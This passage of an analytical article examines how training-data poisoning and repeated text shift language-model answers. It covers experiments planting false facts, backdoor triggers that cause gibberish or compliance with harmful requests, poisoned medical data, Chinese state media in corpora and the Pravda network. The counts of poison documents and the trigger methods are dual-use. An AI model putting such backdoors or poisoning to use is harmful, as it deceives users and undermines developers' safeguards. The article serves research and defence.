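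The results look less like a complete replacement of knowledge when ambiguous answers are excluded. At the 10% ratio, the 3-billion-parameter model gave 8% false and 64% correct answers, so about 11% of its clear answers were false. At the 50% ratio, the reported ranges imply that between 36% and 51% of clear answers were false. Both results are close to the proportions in the new text, as expected if the model matches frequencies.

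The 100% ratio is different because the new text contained no true answers, so any correct answers the model gave must have come from what it had learned earlier. The model evidently retained some of that knowledge, since its rate of false answers stayed well below 100%.

The models' answers in Russian are some evidence that they had learned more than English phrases. The researchers translated the questions by hand and found that correct answers became rarer in Russian too. In English the models increasingly gave the false answer, but in Russian they more often gave neither the correct answer nor the false one, so the false claims had not fully carried over.

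When the researchers asked models to justify false answers, early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) often gave coherent explanations. For example, one answered that the atomic number of helium is 4 because its nucleus contains four protons. Later checkpoints kept the false answers, but their explanations became repetitive or turned into chatter. When asked about Marseille as the capital of France, one responded with text in the voice of a tourist planning a long weekend there and looking for restaurants.

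Churina and colleagues interpret this as evidence that training rewrote the model's internal representation of the facts. But some of the training text was written in the style of forum and social media posts, and the tourist's reply suggests that, at least at the later checkpoints, the model may simply have continued its answer as another post.

### Sudden flips

The models' preferences often stayed stable over many checkpoints and then shifted quickly towards the false answers. This pattern appeared at every model size. When all the new text was false, the shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps.

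Some of this abruptness may come from the measurement. A question counted as flipped once its answer preference fell below zero, so a preference that sank gradually from +0.5 to −0.5 would look like a sudden change from correct to false.

The amount of text is also uncertain. The paper equates 1,000 steps with about 100,000 tokens, but its appendix gives 1,024 tokens per step, which would come to about a million tokens. Padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length, could explain part of the difference.

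### Late layers and partial recovery

The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 processes text through 36 successive layers. To see where the answers changed, Churina and colleagues used a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer to get a provisional answer at that layer. In models trained with at least 50% false texts, the preference for the false answer appeared mainly in layers 25 to 36.

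For example, when asked about the fastest animal, the poisoned model still favored "cheetah" up to about layer 26. The preference then dropped sharply, crossed zero around layer 28 and ended at −11.5 in favor of "tiger". The preference changed earlier on other questions, by layer 9 for one about the zebra.

The late location may partly reflect the limits of the probe. In the middle layers, the average logit difference across questions was close to zero whether or not the model had been trained on much false text, though individual questions varied widely. A logit lens could miss a change there if the model does not yet represent its answer in a form the output step can decode. Pham and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 XL, where competing answers made the model less certain only in its last few layers.

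The researchers also tried to restore the true answers by patching between models, as Pham and colleagues had done. They copied activations from a clean model into a poisoned one and counted an answer as recovered if the model's preference for the true answer went from negative to zero or above. Patching recovered up to 56.8% of poisoned answers. The largest average gains came from layers 29 to 36 in the 3-billion-parameter model and layers 19 to 24 in the smallest one.

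Patching shows that a difference in activations at one point can be enough to change the answer. It does not show that the false claim is stored there, because activations copied from a late layer already reflect most of the clean model's processing of the question. Churina and colleagues describe their evidence as about how the preference is expressed, and do not claim that these layers are necessary for it. Developers also could not use patching to repair a deployed model, since they would need a clean model to supply the activations for every question.

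The paper also concludes that strong preferences for false answers are harder to reverse, but its correlations seem to suggest the opposite. The logit difference before patching, which is lower when the model prefers the false answer more strongly, has a correlation with the gain from patching of −0.58 in the smallest model and −0.74 in the 3-billion-parameter one. Gains were therefore larger where the false preference was stronger. Either the description of the measurements or the conclusion must be wrong.

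### A corpus about nothing else

The main limit on these results is that the training text consisted only of statements about the tested questions. Because of computing costs, the researchers used 52 of the 212 items they had prepared. Training ran for about 12,000 steps, or up to 12 million tokens, roughly 236,000 per question. Even at the 10% ratio, a model could therefore be trained on over 20,000 tokens supporting each false answer.

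A company updating a model would normally train it on much more varied text. A false claim about France's capital would be a tiny part of that text, and other passages about Paris would keep reinforcing the correct answer. The experiment shows that concentrated repetition can change answers a model previously got right, but not how many copies this would take in a web-scale corpus.

Narrow training can also harm a model when its content is true. After training on false texts, the 3-billion-parameter model's average score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell from 0.53 to between 0.37 and 0.41. A control model of the same size, trained on the same schedule without the false claims, lost about as much, 0.15 to 0.17 by the later checkpoints. The 7-billion-parameter models lost more, between 0.21 and 0.27 on average, but had no control of their own size. Churina and colleagues attribute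 the drop to the false claims, but their experiment does not establish that.

Scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness, hardly changed. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.24 before poisoning and averaged between 0.24 and 0.26 afterward. A developer who relied on this benchmark would have missed the change in the 52 answers, because general tests rarely include questions about the particular facts that someone has altered.

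### The share and the number of false documents

A larger corpus dilutes a false claim's influence only if that influence depends on the claim's share of the corpus rather than on the number of documents that repeat it. Churina and colleagues cannot tell which matters because their corpora were all about the same size, so raising the false share from 10% to 50% also multiplied the number of false texts by five.

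Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the two separately. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 documents planted to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular string, called a trigger. In the main experiment, the intended behaviour was writing gibberish.

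The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. With 250 documents, the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 is enough to make the text noticeably worse.

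Larger models learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution. The researchers so also trained the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The number of planted documents still mattered much more than their share of the text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for two other behaviours:

- In a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the openly documented Pythia family, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Success depended mainly on how many planted examples it had seen.
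- In Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Here the examples were part of fine-tuning, a later stage that uses a smaller set of selected examples. For the Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

None of these behaviours involves accepting a false claim. A model that writes gibberish after an unusual string still answers ordinary questions as it did before. The result therefore does not mean that 250 web pages are enough to make a model give the wrong opening year for a bridge.

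Repeating a false claim probably has a different effect from planting a trigger, because the corpus usually also contains pages that state the true claim. A trigger is chosen to be rare, so almost all the documents that show what follows it are planted ones, however much other text the corpus contains.

Suppose *f* documents give a false answer and *t* documents give the true answer to the same question. A model that matches frequencies gives the false answer a probability of

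q = f / (f + t)

This formula does not include the size of the rest of the corpus. For a trigger, *t* is close to zero, so *q* is close to 1 whether the corpus contains one billion or twenty billion documents. The model still needs enough examples to learn the association, which may be why 250 documents worked and 100 did not.

With forty false and ten true pages about the bridge, *q* is 0.8. If the corpus becomes 20 times larger and the number of true pages grows with it, to 200, *q* falls to about 0.17, but if the corpus grows and nobody writes anything more about the bridge, *q* remains 0.8. On this reasoning, a fixed number of false pages is most dangerous on subjects that few other people write about. For a well-documented fact, the number of pages that contradict the false claim should matter as well.

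The backdoor experiments did not test this inference from the frequency argument. Krestnikov's results on mathematics fit it, since models increasingly preferred a consistent false rule as its share of the solutions grew. A direct test would plant a fixed number of false documents in corpora of different sizes and separately vary the number of documents that state the truth.

The spacing of the planted documents during training may also matter. Souly and colleagues found that their models needed more of them when many fell into the same batch, the group of texts that a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn a new behaviour. If the same applies to factual claims, copies scattered through training would have more effect than the same number concentrated in a few batches.

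Later training can also weaken what a model has learned. In the language-switching experiment, the backdoor slowly became less reliable as the researchers continued training on clean text. The speed of this decline varied with how they had mixed in the planted examples, but three cases were too few to explain why. They did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic post-training.

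### Medical misinformation in a large corpus

An experiment by Alber, Yang and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, came closer to testing false claims in a realistic mix of training data. They added false medical information to a widely used training dataset, according to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that 2,000 articles containing vaccine misinformation replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%.

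The planted articles contained medical falsehoods, and the model produced more harmful medical text. This outcome is closer to asserting a false claim than producing gibberish after a trigger is. But a count of harmful completions combines many possible statements, so unlike an answer preference, it does not show whether the model's answer to a particular question changed from true to false. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the researchers used adversarial prompts, so the 4.8% does not measure how often an ordinary patient's question would produce a harmful answer.

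The review also reports that the poisoned models performed as well as before on standard language benchmarks. TruthfulQA scores were similarly stable in Churina and colleagues' experiment. In both cases, tests of general ability did not detect changes in how the models handled the subject of the false text.

The three experiments differ too much in their outcomes for their numbers to serve as estimates of a common threshold:

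| Experiment | Planted text | Share of training tokens or texts | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churina and colleagues | False statements about 52 questions | 10% to 100% of texts | Answers to the same questions |
| Souly and colleagues, main experiment | 250 documents | 0.00016% to 0.0035% of tokens | Gibberish after a trigger |
| Alber and colleagues | 2,000 articles | 0.001% of tokens | More harmful medical text |

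The result at 0.001% also cannot show whether the effect depends on the articles' share of the training data or on their number, because using 2,000 articles in 100 billion tokens fixes both. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, the same effect would require 200,000 such articles if the share matters, but only 2,000 if the number does.

Eric Oermann, the neurosurgeon whose team ran the study, told NYU Langone that language models rely heavily on unverified training data, which makes them vulnerable to inaccurate information. Futurism reports the researchers' view that attackers need only "host harmful information online". The experiment did not test this, because the researchers put the articles into the dataset themselves. On the web, a crawler would first have to find the pages, and their text would have to get through extraction, filtering and deduplication.

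## One text published by many outlets: Chinese state scripts and press releases

A government that controls the press can get its wording into web corpora without access to any developer's training data, because newspapers print the text it gives them and other sites copy the newspapers. Press releases spread in much the same way, although nobody forces an outlet to use them. In both cases, many pages can contain text by one author.

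Waight, Yang and colleagues followed Chinese state media along this route in six studies, published as *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, May 2026). They use "state-coordinated media" to mean scripted news, whose wording comes from China's Publicity Department, and the articles selected for Xuexi Qiangguo, the Chinese Communist Party's official study app.

Much of this material may be accurate. The studies measure how favorably a model describes China's leaders and institutions, while the experiments on repetition measure false answers.

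### Official wording in a web corpus

The first study searched CulturaX, an open multilingual training dataset derived from Common Crawl, for text that overlaps with state-coordinated media. The Chinese part of CulturaX contains 189.5 million documents. The researchers describe their method in *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data*. Software split each document into words, since written Chinese has no spaces between them, and listed every run of five consecutive words. It then compared these lists with those of the state articles, using cosine similarity:

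cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here *a* and *b* are vectors that record how often each five-word run occurs in each of the two texts. If no run occurs twice within a text, the formula reduces to s / √(mn), where *m* and *n* are the numbers of runs in the two texts and *s* is the number they share. The result is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no run in common. A document counted as a match if it scored 0.2 or above.

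Suppose a scripted article and a web page each contain 500 runs. They match if they share 100, so a single copied passage of 104 words is enough. A page that reprints the whole article among other material still matches if it is up to 25 times as long as the article. The method therefore finds partial copies that a comparison of whole documents would miss, but it misses thorough rewordings. It also cannot distinguish a reprint from an article that quotes the official text at length to criticize it, or from a page that took the same speech from somewhere else.

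About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. The rate was much higher among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, and highest, at 24%, for keywords about plenums of the party's Central Committee. These higher rates matter more for a model's answers than the average does, because text about cooking or football does little to dilute official wording about the Central Committee.

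Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, according to *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*, UC San Diego's press release about the study. A developer who blocked all those domains would remove about 370,000 documents and keep about 2.7 million. Some of the remaining documents may come from news sites missing from the researchers' list, but most of the official wording evidently appears at web addresses that don't indicate its source.

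Documents from two government domains make up 1.65% of the corpus, almost the same share as the documents that match scripted or curated news. The two groups must be largely different documents, because matches from all known government or news domains amount to only 0.2% of the corpus, so the overlap can be at most that large.

In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, says language models "separate the message from the messenger." In CulturaX, much of that separation had already happened on the web before any model trained on the text.

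The researchers also point out that there are about 41 times as many matches as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The ratio is this high partly because Wikipedia makes up only about 0.04% of the Chinese documents in the dataset. A developer who added a full copy of Wikipedia, or repeated it during training, would get a very different ratio.

### Completing official phrases

CulturaX is open, but the makers of commercial models do not disclose their training data. In the second study, Waight and colleagues therefore gave a completion test to five commercial models: GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet. Each model received the first half of each of 2,000 phrases, which were 20 words long. Half of the phrases were distinctive of state-coordinated media and half came from general web text in CulturaX.

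*Memorization Evidence* counted a phrase as memorized if the number of edits needed to turn the model's continuation into the original, divided by the length, was below 0.4. For an ending of 20 characters, this allows up to seven edits. By that standard, the models completed 3% to 10% of the official phrases, which was at or above their rate for general web text.

Official Chinese prose is formulaic, so a model might correctly continue a phrase from it without having memorized that phrase. The general web phrases are probably less formulaic, so they only partly control for this. The models also had to supply only about ten words, with errors allowed, and Cooper and colleagues found even exact short matches unreliable. Their control would also help here if it used official phrases that first appeared after a model's training data ended.

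The researchers later repeated the test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found higher rates. Some of the increase may come from changes to the test. The original test compared the expected ending with only the beginning of a model's output, whereas the new one looks for the best match anywhere in the output. The researchers rescored the older models with the new method, but those models had been limited to 64 tokens of output. The newer ones could write 256, which left more room for a match. The researchers also explicitly told the newer models to continue the text without commentary.

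### Continual pretraining on scripted news

In the third study, the researchers continued pretraining Meta's Llama 2 13B on scripted news. For comparison, they trained other copies on unscripted news from state-controlled media or on general Chinese text from CulturaX. They then asked the models about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and compared each answer with one from a baseline model that had been trained to follow instructions but had no additional pretraining. A result of 50% would mean the new text made no difference.

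According to *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, scripted news had the strongest effect on the model's answers, followed by unscripted state media and then general web text, and all three moved the answers in the same direction. After training on only 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave the more favorable answer in about 80% of comparisons when the questions were in Chinese.

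When asked whether China is an autocracy, the baseline model answered that it is, with power concentrated in the central government. After training on state-coordinated documents, the model denied this and called China a democratic country, according to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. The training changed the substance of that answer as well as its tone. The 80% figure does not show how often the substance changed, because a slightly warmer adjective can decide a comparison as easily as a reversed claim.

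The two comparison corpora are the main strength of this study. Any additional Chinese text could change how a model writes in Chinese, so a comparison with the baseline alone would not show that official wording was responsible. However, the general web text also contains some official wording. If 1.64% of it matches state-coordinated media, a random sample of 6,400 documents contains about 105 such texts. These might cause part of the general corpus's effect, in which case the difference between the corpora understates the effect of scripted news.

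The effect carried over to other languages. It was largest in those with similar writing systems, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share tokens with the simplified Chinese training text, and weaker in English. Churina and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models on false statements in English and questioned them in Russian.

The researchers urge caution about the size of the effect because a model tends to give more weight to the documents it trained on last. Scripted news was also the only text the model trained on at that stage, whereas it makes up a small part of CulturaX. The experiment shows that such text can change a model's answers, but it does not measure how much it changed those of any commercial model.

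The experiment also does not isolate the effect of copying, because the three corpora differed in content and the researchers did not vary how many times the same text appeared. To measure the effect of repetition, they would have to compare, for example, 6,400 different scripted articles with 640 articles repeated ten times each.

### Asking in Chinese and in English

If commercial models trained on similar text, their answers about China should be more favorable in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this by putting the same political questions to a model in both languages. The researchers translated the answers so that a judge could compare them in one language, and asked which answer reflected more positively on the leader or institution. For the main results, GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude 3 Opus judged the Claude models. Fortune (2026) reports how often the answer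 to the Chinese prompt won:

| Model | Chinese-prompt answer more favorable |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so any preference the model has for its own style when judging its answers would not obviously favor either language. Human ratings gave a similar result. Nine annotators compared answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which prompt each came from, and they rated the Chinese-prompt answer more favorable in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions unrelated to China, the result was no different from chance, which counts against the idea that the model is simply more polite in Chinese.

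Researchers who write their own questions may happen to choose those with the largest gaps. The fifth study therefore used questions that real people had asked, from Chinese question-and-answer sites and from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and found the same pattern. Waight and colleagues also report the pattern for questions about Russia and North Korea. Friendly coverage of those governments in Chinese state media could explain this, but so could other differences between Chinese and English text.

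*Model Audit* repeated the comparison on nine newer models with 828 questions about six countries. A panel of six language models judged the answers. Every model was again more favorable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese.

In the replication, the researchers changed one rule that might affect the result. In the original audits, the judge compared refusals like any other answer, and they usually lost to substantive ones. A model that refused more questions in one language would therefore have seemed less favorable in that language than in the other. The replication excluded every question that a model refused in either language. This removed more than a fifth of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results for those two models cover only the questions they answered in both languages.

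DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows a limit of comparing languages, since the gap between them can be small in a model with a very strong slant. Its Chinese answer was the more favorable one in only 59% of comparisons about China, because its English answers were already strongly favorable. It called China's political system a "whole-process people's democracy" in English too.

To compare the models directly, the researchers used a Bradley-Terry model for *Cross-Model Audit*. It assigns each combination of model and language a score *s* such that

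odds that *i* beats *j* = exp(sᵢ − sⱼ)

The researchers arranged the nine models in a ring and compared each only with its two neighbors, in both languages. They linked the languages through the earlier comparisons within each model. Most differences between models are therefore inferred through chains of comparisons. By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favorable to China in either language, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. Odds of 40 to 1 correspond to winning about 98% of comparisons.

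### Thirty-seven countries

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The media in such a country are more likely to have shaped the text available in that language. For each country, the researchers asked political questions in English and in the local language, then compared the result with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

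In countries with less press freedom, models described the government more favorably in the local language than in English. In countries with high press-freedom scores, the answers differed little between languages, and in a few the local-language answers were slightly less favorable. *Cross-National Audit* repeated the study with newer models and found the same relationship, again after excluding refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%.

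Waight and colleagues call this result correlational. Countries with little press freedom may also have less text online in their languages, and models may handle those languages less well. The English-language text also affects the comparison. If English-language journalists write especially critically about authoritarian governments, the gap will widen even when the local-language text is fairly neutral.

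### Other explanations for the pattern

The researchers write in Good Authority that no single study could "definitively prove our claim", so they rely on the studies taken together. They changed a model's training data only in the continual-pretraining study. In the audits, they controlled the language of the question, so they can attribute differences in the answers to the language, but not to any particular property of it, because Chinese and English training data differ in much besides the amount of state media.

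Post-training is one possible explanation, since a company may have taught its model to discuss political repression frankly but used mostly English examples. A model might also infer where the user lives from the language of the question and give the answer a reader there would expect. Both explanations could hold without any scripted news in the training data, but they don't explain why the local-language gap correlates with press freedom across so many countries.

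Censorship could also make the available text more favorable to a government by deleting criticism and leading people to stop writing it, even if nobody copies an official article. This would still be an effect of state control, and Waight and colleagues include it in "institutional influence". But it matters for the question of repetition, because the audits cannot separate the effect of many official pages from the effect of few critical ones. In the frequency formula q = f / (f + t), a larger *f* and a smaller *t* both raise *q*.

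Chatbots that search the web can also answer differently across languages because of what they retrieve. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 AI tools with ten false pro-China claims for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% of the time in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the difference to the information sources and systems the tools rely on in each language. If each tool answered once per claim, the gap is about ten answers. It could come from retrieval alone, without any difference in the weights.

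Developers could test the full argument by training two otherwise identical models from scratch, one on CulturaX as it stands and one on CulturaX without the 3.1 million matching documents. Comparing the models' answers would show how that text affects them at its natural share of the corpus. The replications don't replace this test. They show that the audit results aren't limited to models that companies have since retired, but the continual pretraining results on the project's site are still those for Llama 2 13B.

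Margaret Roberts, another of the researchers, stresses in the UC San Diego release that the findings are not evidence that AI companies wanted to please these governments, or that the governments control their media with chatbots in mind. By her account, the scripted news is data pollution rather than data poisoning. The researchers expect governments to try to influence chatbots this way deliberately now that the route is known.

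### State media's share of web text, by language

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how much text comes from state media in many more languages. They took a list of state outlets, checked their web addresses, and extracted every page at those addresses from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart FineWeb-2, which gave them 118 million articles in 114 languages. They count editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, but label them separately from outlets under government control.

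The share varies greatly between languages:

| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

State-controlled outlets supply about 10% of all pages in Uyghur. These outlets may belong to any government that publishes in the language, so the figure doesn't measure Beijing's influence alone. The share is much smaller in languages with more text online, at 3.4% for Turkish, 1.0% for Russian and 0.2% for Chinese.

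The Chinese figure is about an eighth of the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The two studies used different corpora, and Li, Haider and colleagues looked for the addresses of state outlets, while Waight and colleagues looked for the wording of state articles wherever it appeared. If official text in other languages has spread to unofficial sites to a similar extent, the shares in the table understate the amount of official wording.

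In English, controlled outlets accounted for 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Most of the recent jump occurred because independent broadcasters began to block crawlers in 2024. Their page counts fell several-fold, while those of controlled outlets changed far less. State media as a whole also shrank from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages, so the share of all English pages that came from controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% in 2013 to 0.18% in 2025.

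The result also depends on which edition of the classification is used. Li, Haider and colleagues applied the 2025 edition to every year. That edition moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With the 2022 edition, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

Removing duplicates across the whole dataset would cut the 118 million articles to 58 million. FineWeb's developers remove duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that stays online can enter the corpus again each time the crawler returns. The researchers kept the repeats because models trained on FineWeb are trained on them too. An outlet that allows crawlers year after year therefore gains copies relative to one that blocks them, even if nobody republishes its articles.

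These counts show how much of this text is available for training, but not how it affects a model. Li, Haider and colleagues tested how retrieved articles affect answers. When they gave models articles from the state media of one country in a territorial dispute, the models' answers moved toward that country's claims. English-language articles, which state outlets write for foreign readers, had the strongest effect.

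### One press release in several versions

The publicity for the study by Waight and colleagues is a small example of one text appearing in several places. The UC San Diego release and NYU News' *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Data* (2026) both open with the words "Ask an AI model the same political question in two different languages". A blog reposted the NYU version nine days after the study came out. The headlines differ by a word or two, and the universities describe who did the research differently. UC San Diego lists five institutions, while the NYU version has "New York University researchers and their colleagues".

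The researchers opened their own article in Good Authority with the same sentence. Princeton SPIA wrote a separate summary but included a long quotation from Stewart that also appears in the UC San Diego release. In the quotation, Stewart describes how the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps and reposts until it seems to be part of the broader information environment.

Other outlets used their own words. Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses* paraphrases the argument and quotes the *Nature* article. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, worked largely from the article and quoted it at length. Reading the original protects a journalist from errors in a press release but adds no new evidence about Chinese media, so all these pages count as one source for the finding.

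Deduplication might reduce the two university releases to one, but it would probably leave the Princeton summary and the stories by Blueprint for Free Speech and Hendrix. So a training corpus could contain four or five apparently separate reports of one study.

The description of the documents also changed as the finding was repeated. The project's site reports that 1.64% of documents passed a threshold of similarity to scripted or curated articles, about 41 times Chinese Wikipedia's share. The UC San Diego release fairly summarizes these as documents with "substantial phrasing overlap". Good Authority describes them as state-produced news content that is 41 times more common than Chinese Wikipedia, and the Princeton summary calls them state-scripted news. These later versions mention neither the threshold nor the study app.

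The changes are small, and a reader would get roughly the right idea. But the researchers and their universities made them before any outside journalist was involved, so later stories could repeat the stronger wording faithfully. The release gives the highest match rate as 23%, while the project's site gives 24%, so a news story with the lower figure probably traces back to the release.

This example shows how copies and rewordings of one announcement accumulate on the web, but it is not evidence that any model has learned from them. A single well-publicized study also cannot establish how often news stories copy or overstate press releases.

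### The CGTN release in Llama's weights

In one case from 2023, there is better evidence that a press release reached a model's weights. CGTN, the international channel of China's state broadcaster, issued an English release to promote *The Legacy of War*, its documentary about the Iraq War. The release came out around the twentieth anniversary of the invasion, as US President Joe Biden was about to host his second Summit for Democracy. CGTN sent it out through PR Newswire, a commercial service that distributes companies' announcements to news sites.

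DFRLab gave part of this text to the largest Llama 3.1 base model, which reproduced the rest almost word for word. The model also gave the documentary's correct title when the auditors changed the settings that control how it selects tokens.

DFRLab connects the case with Glassbridge, the network of Chinese public-relations firms whose articles Common Crawl mostly failed to capture because they load through JavaScript. The same sites also host paid press releases in ordinary HTML, which the crawler can read, so these seem to have entered the archive.

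The completion cannot show which page the model learned from, however, because a release sent through a wire service may appear on PR Newswire's site, Glassbridge's sites and those of any other outlet that runs it. Kandpal and colleagues found that recitation rises steeply with the number of copies, so wide distribution may explain why the model could recite the release. DFRLab does not report how many copies Common Crawl held.

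Predictable wording is a weak explanation here. A model might guess a documentary title as conventional as *The Legacy of War*, but not most of a specific release. In further tests, the model produced the correct phone numbers and web addresses of firms linked to Glassbridge when given their names. A model can't work out a phone number from a firm's name, so it must have learned these numbers from some page.

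The auditors did not test whether the release affected the model's answers to questions about the Iraq War, the summit or China. To find out, researchers could repeat the design that Waight and colleagues used for scripted news, replacing the scripts with press releases and comparing them with independent reports on the same events.

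## The Pravda network and the dispute over its effect

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. As with Chinese scripted news, many pages carry text from a few sources, but in the Pravda network one operator runs the sites that copy the text. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

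NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that the network started in April 2022 and had grown to 150 domains aimed at 49 countries by early 2025. About 40 were Russian-language sites named after Ukrainian cities and regions, about 70 targeted Europe, and about 30 targeted countries elsewhere. The rest covered themes such as NATO or Donald Trump.

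The network collects material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and produces no original reporting. The German public broadcaster NDR found that 80% of the German edition's sources were Telegram channels, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. A Pravda page is therefore never an independent source, and 150 pages repeating a claim add nothing to the evidence for it.

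### How much the network publishes

The usual estimate is that the Pravda network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, reached this figure by counting an average of 20,273 articles per 48 hours in a sample of the network's sites and scaling that up to a year. The group thinks the true number is higher because its sample left out some of the most active sites.

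In NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025), co-CEO Steven Brill gives a later, less reliable figure of about 18,000 articles on average for each of the network's false claims. This figure may come from dividing the network's 3.6 million articles by the 207 false claims NewsGuard had counted, which gives about 17,400. That calculation would assume that every article promotes one of the 207 claims, but NDR found that many of the German articles just present Russia favorably or portray Germany as a country in decline.

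The Pravda network's German edition published more than 800,000 articles in the three years after June 2023, an average of over 700 a day, but only about 100 a day in June 2026. If both figures are right, its output has fallen sharply. But the network as a whole had grown to more than 200 sites by December 2025, according to NewsGuard, and DFRLab wrote in April 2026 that the network's output was still rising.

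### What the network is for

NewsGuard wrote that it had "confirmed" that the network targets chatbots instead of human readers, and DFRLab considers this almost certain. Their evidence is indirect. One of the network's English-language sites averaged 955 unique visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for RT's main site, and the network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. In *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, the American Sunlight Project inferred an automated audience because it found the sites so hard for people to use. Viginum also documented search engine optimization, which pushes pages higher in search results.

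These facts show that the sites attract few regular readers, but an operator might accept that if it wants to reach people through search engines, supply pages for other propagandists to link to, or impress whoever pays for the work. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Russian influence campaigns often exaggerate their success to justify their budgets. The network started seven months before ChatGPT's release, so chatbots were probably not its original target, although the operator may have started targeting them later.

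NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But Dougan is known for his own fake local news sites, and NewsGuard gives no evidence that he speaks for TigerWeb. In a post for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), the researcher Alena Radina cites his boast that his websites had infected about 35% of the world's AI. He may have taken that number from NewsGuard's audits, which found chatbots repeating Russian falsehoods at similar rates.

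The evidence of such a purpose is more direct for another Russian operator, the Social Design Agency, a company under US, British and EU sanctions. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* summarizes Bloomberg's reporting on 73 leaked documents about the company. One proposal was to create about 200,000 web pages for Germany and edit at least 100 items a month, both to influence search results and to "train" six AI platforms. No such document about the Pravda network seems to have become public.

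### Two audits with different results

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false stories in a third of their answers. Seven months later, Alyukov and colleagues published an audit in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that put the rate at 5%.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2) |
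| Prompts | 15 false stories, each in three styles | 13 questions, 5 of them adapted from NewsGuard |
| Repetition | None reported | 4 instances in Manchester and 4 in Bern |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers repeating a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers linking to Pravda sites | 12% | 8% |

The two audits differ much more in how often chatbots repeated a false claim than in how often they linked to Pravda sites. Much of the difference in repetition depends on how the prompts were worded.

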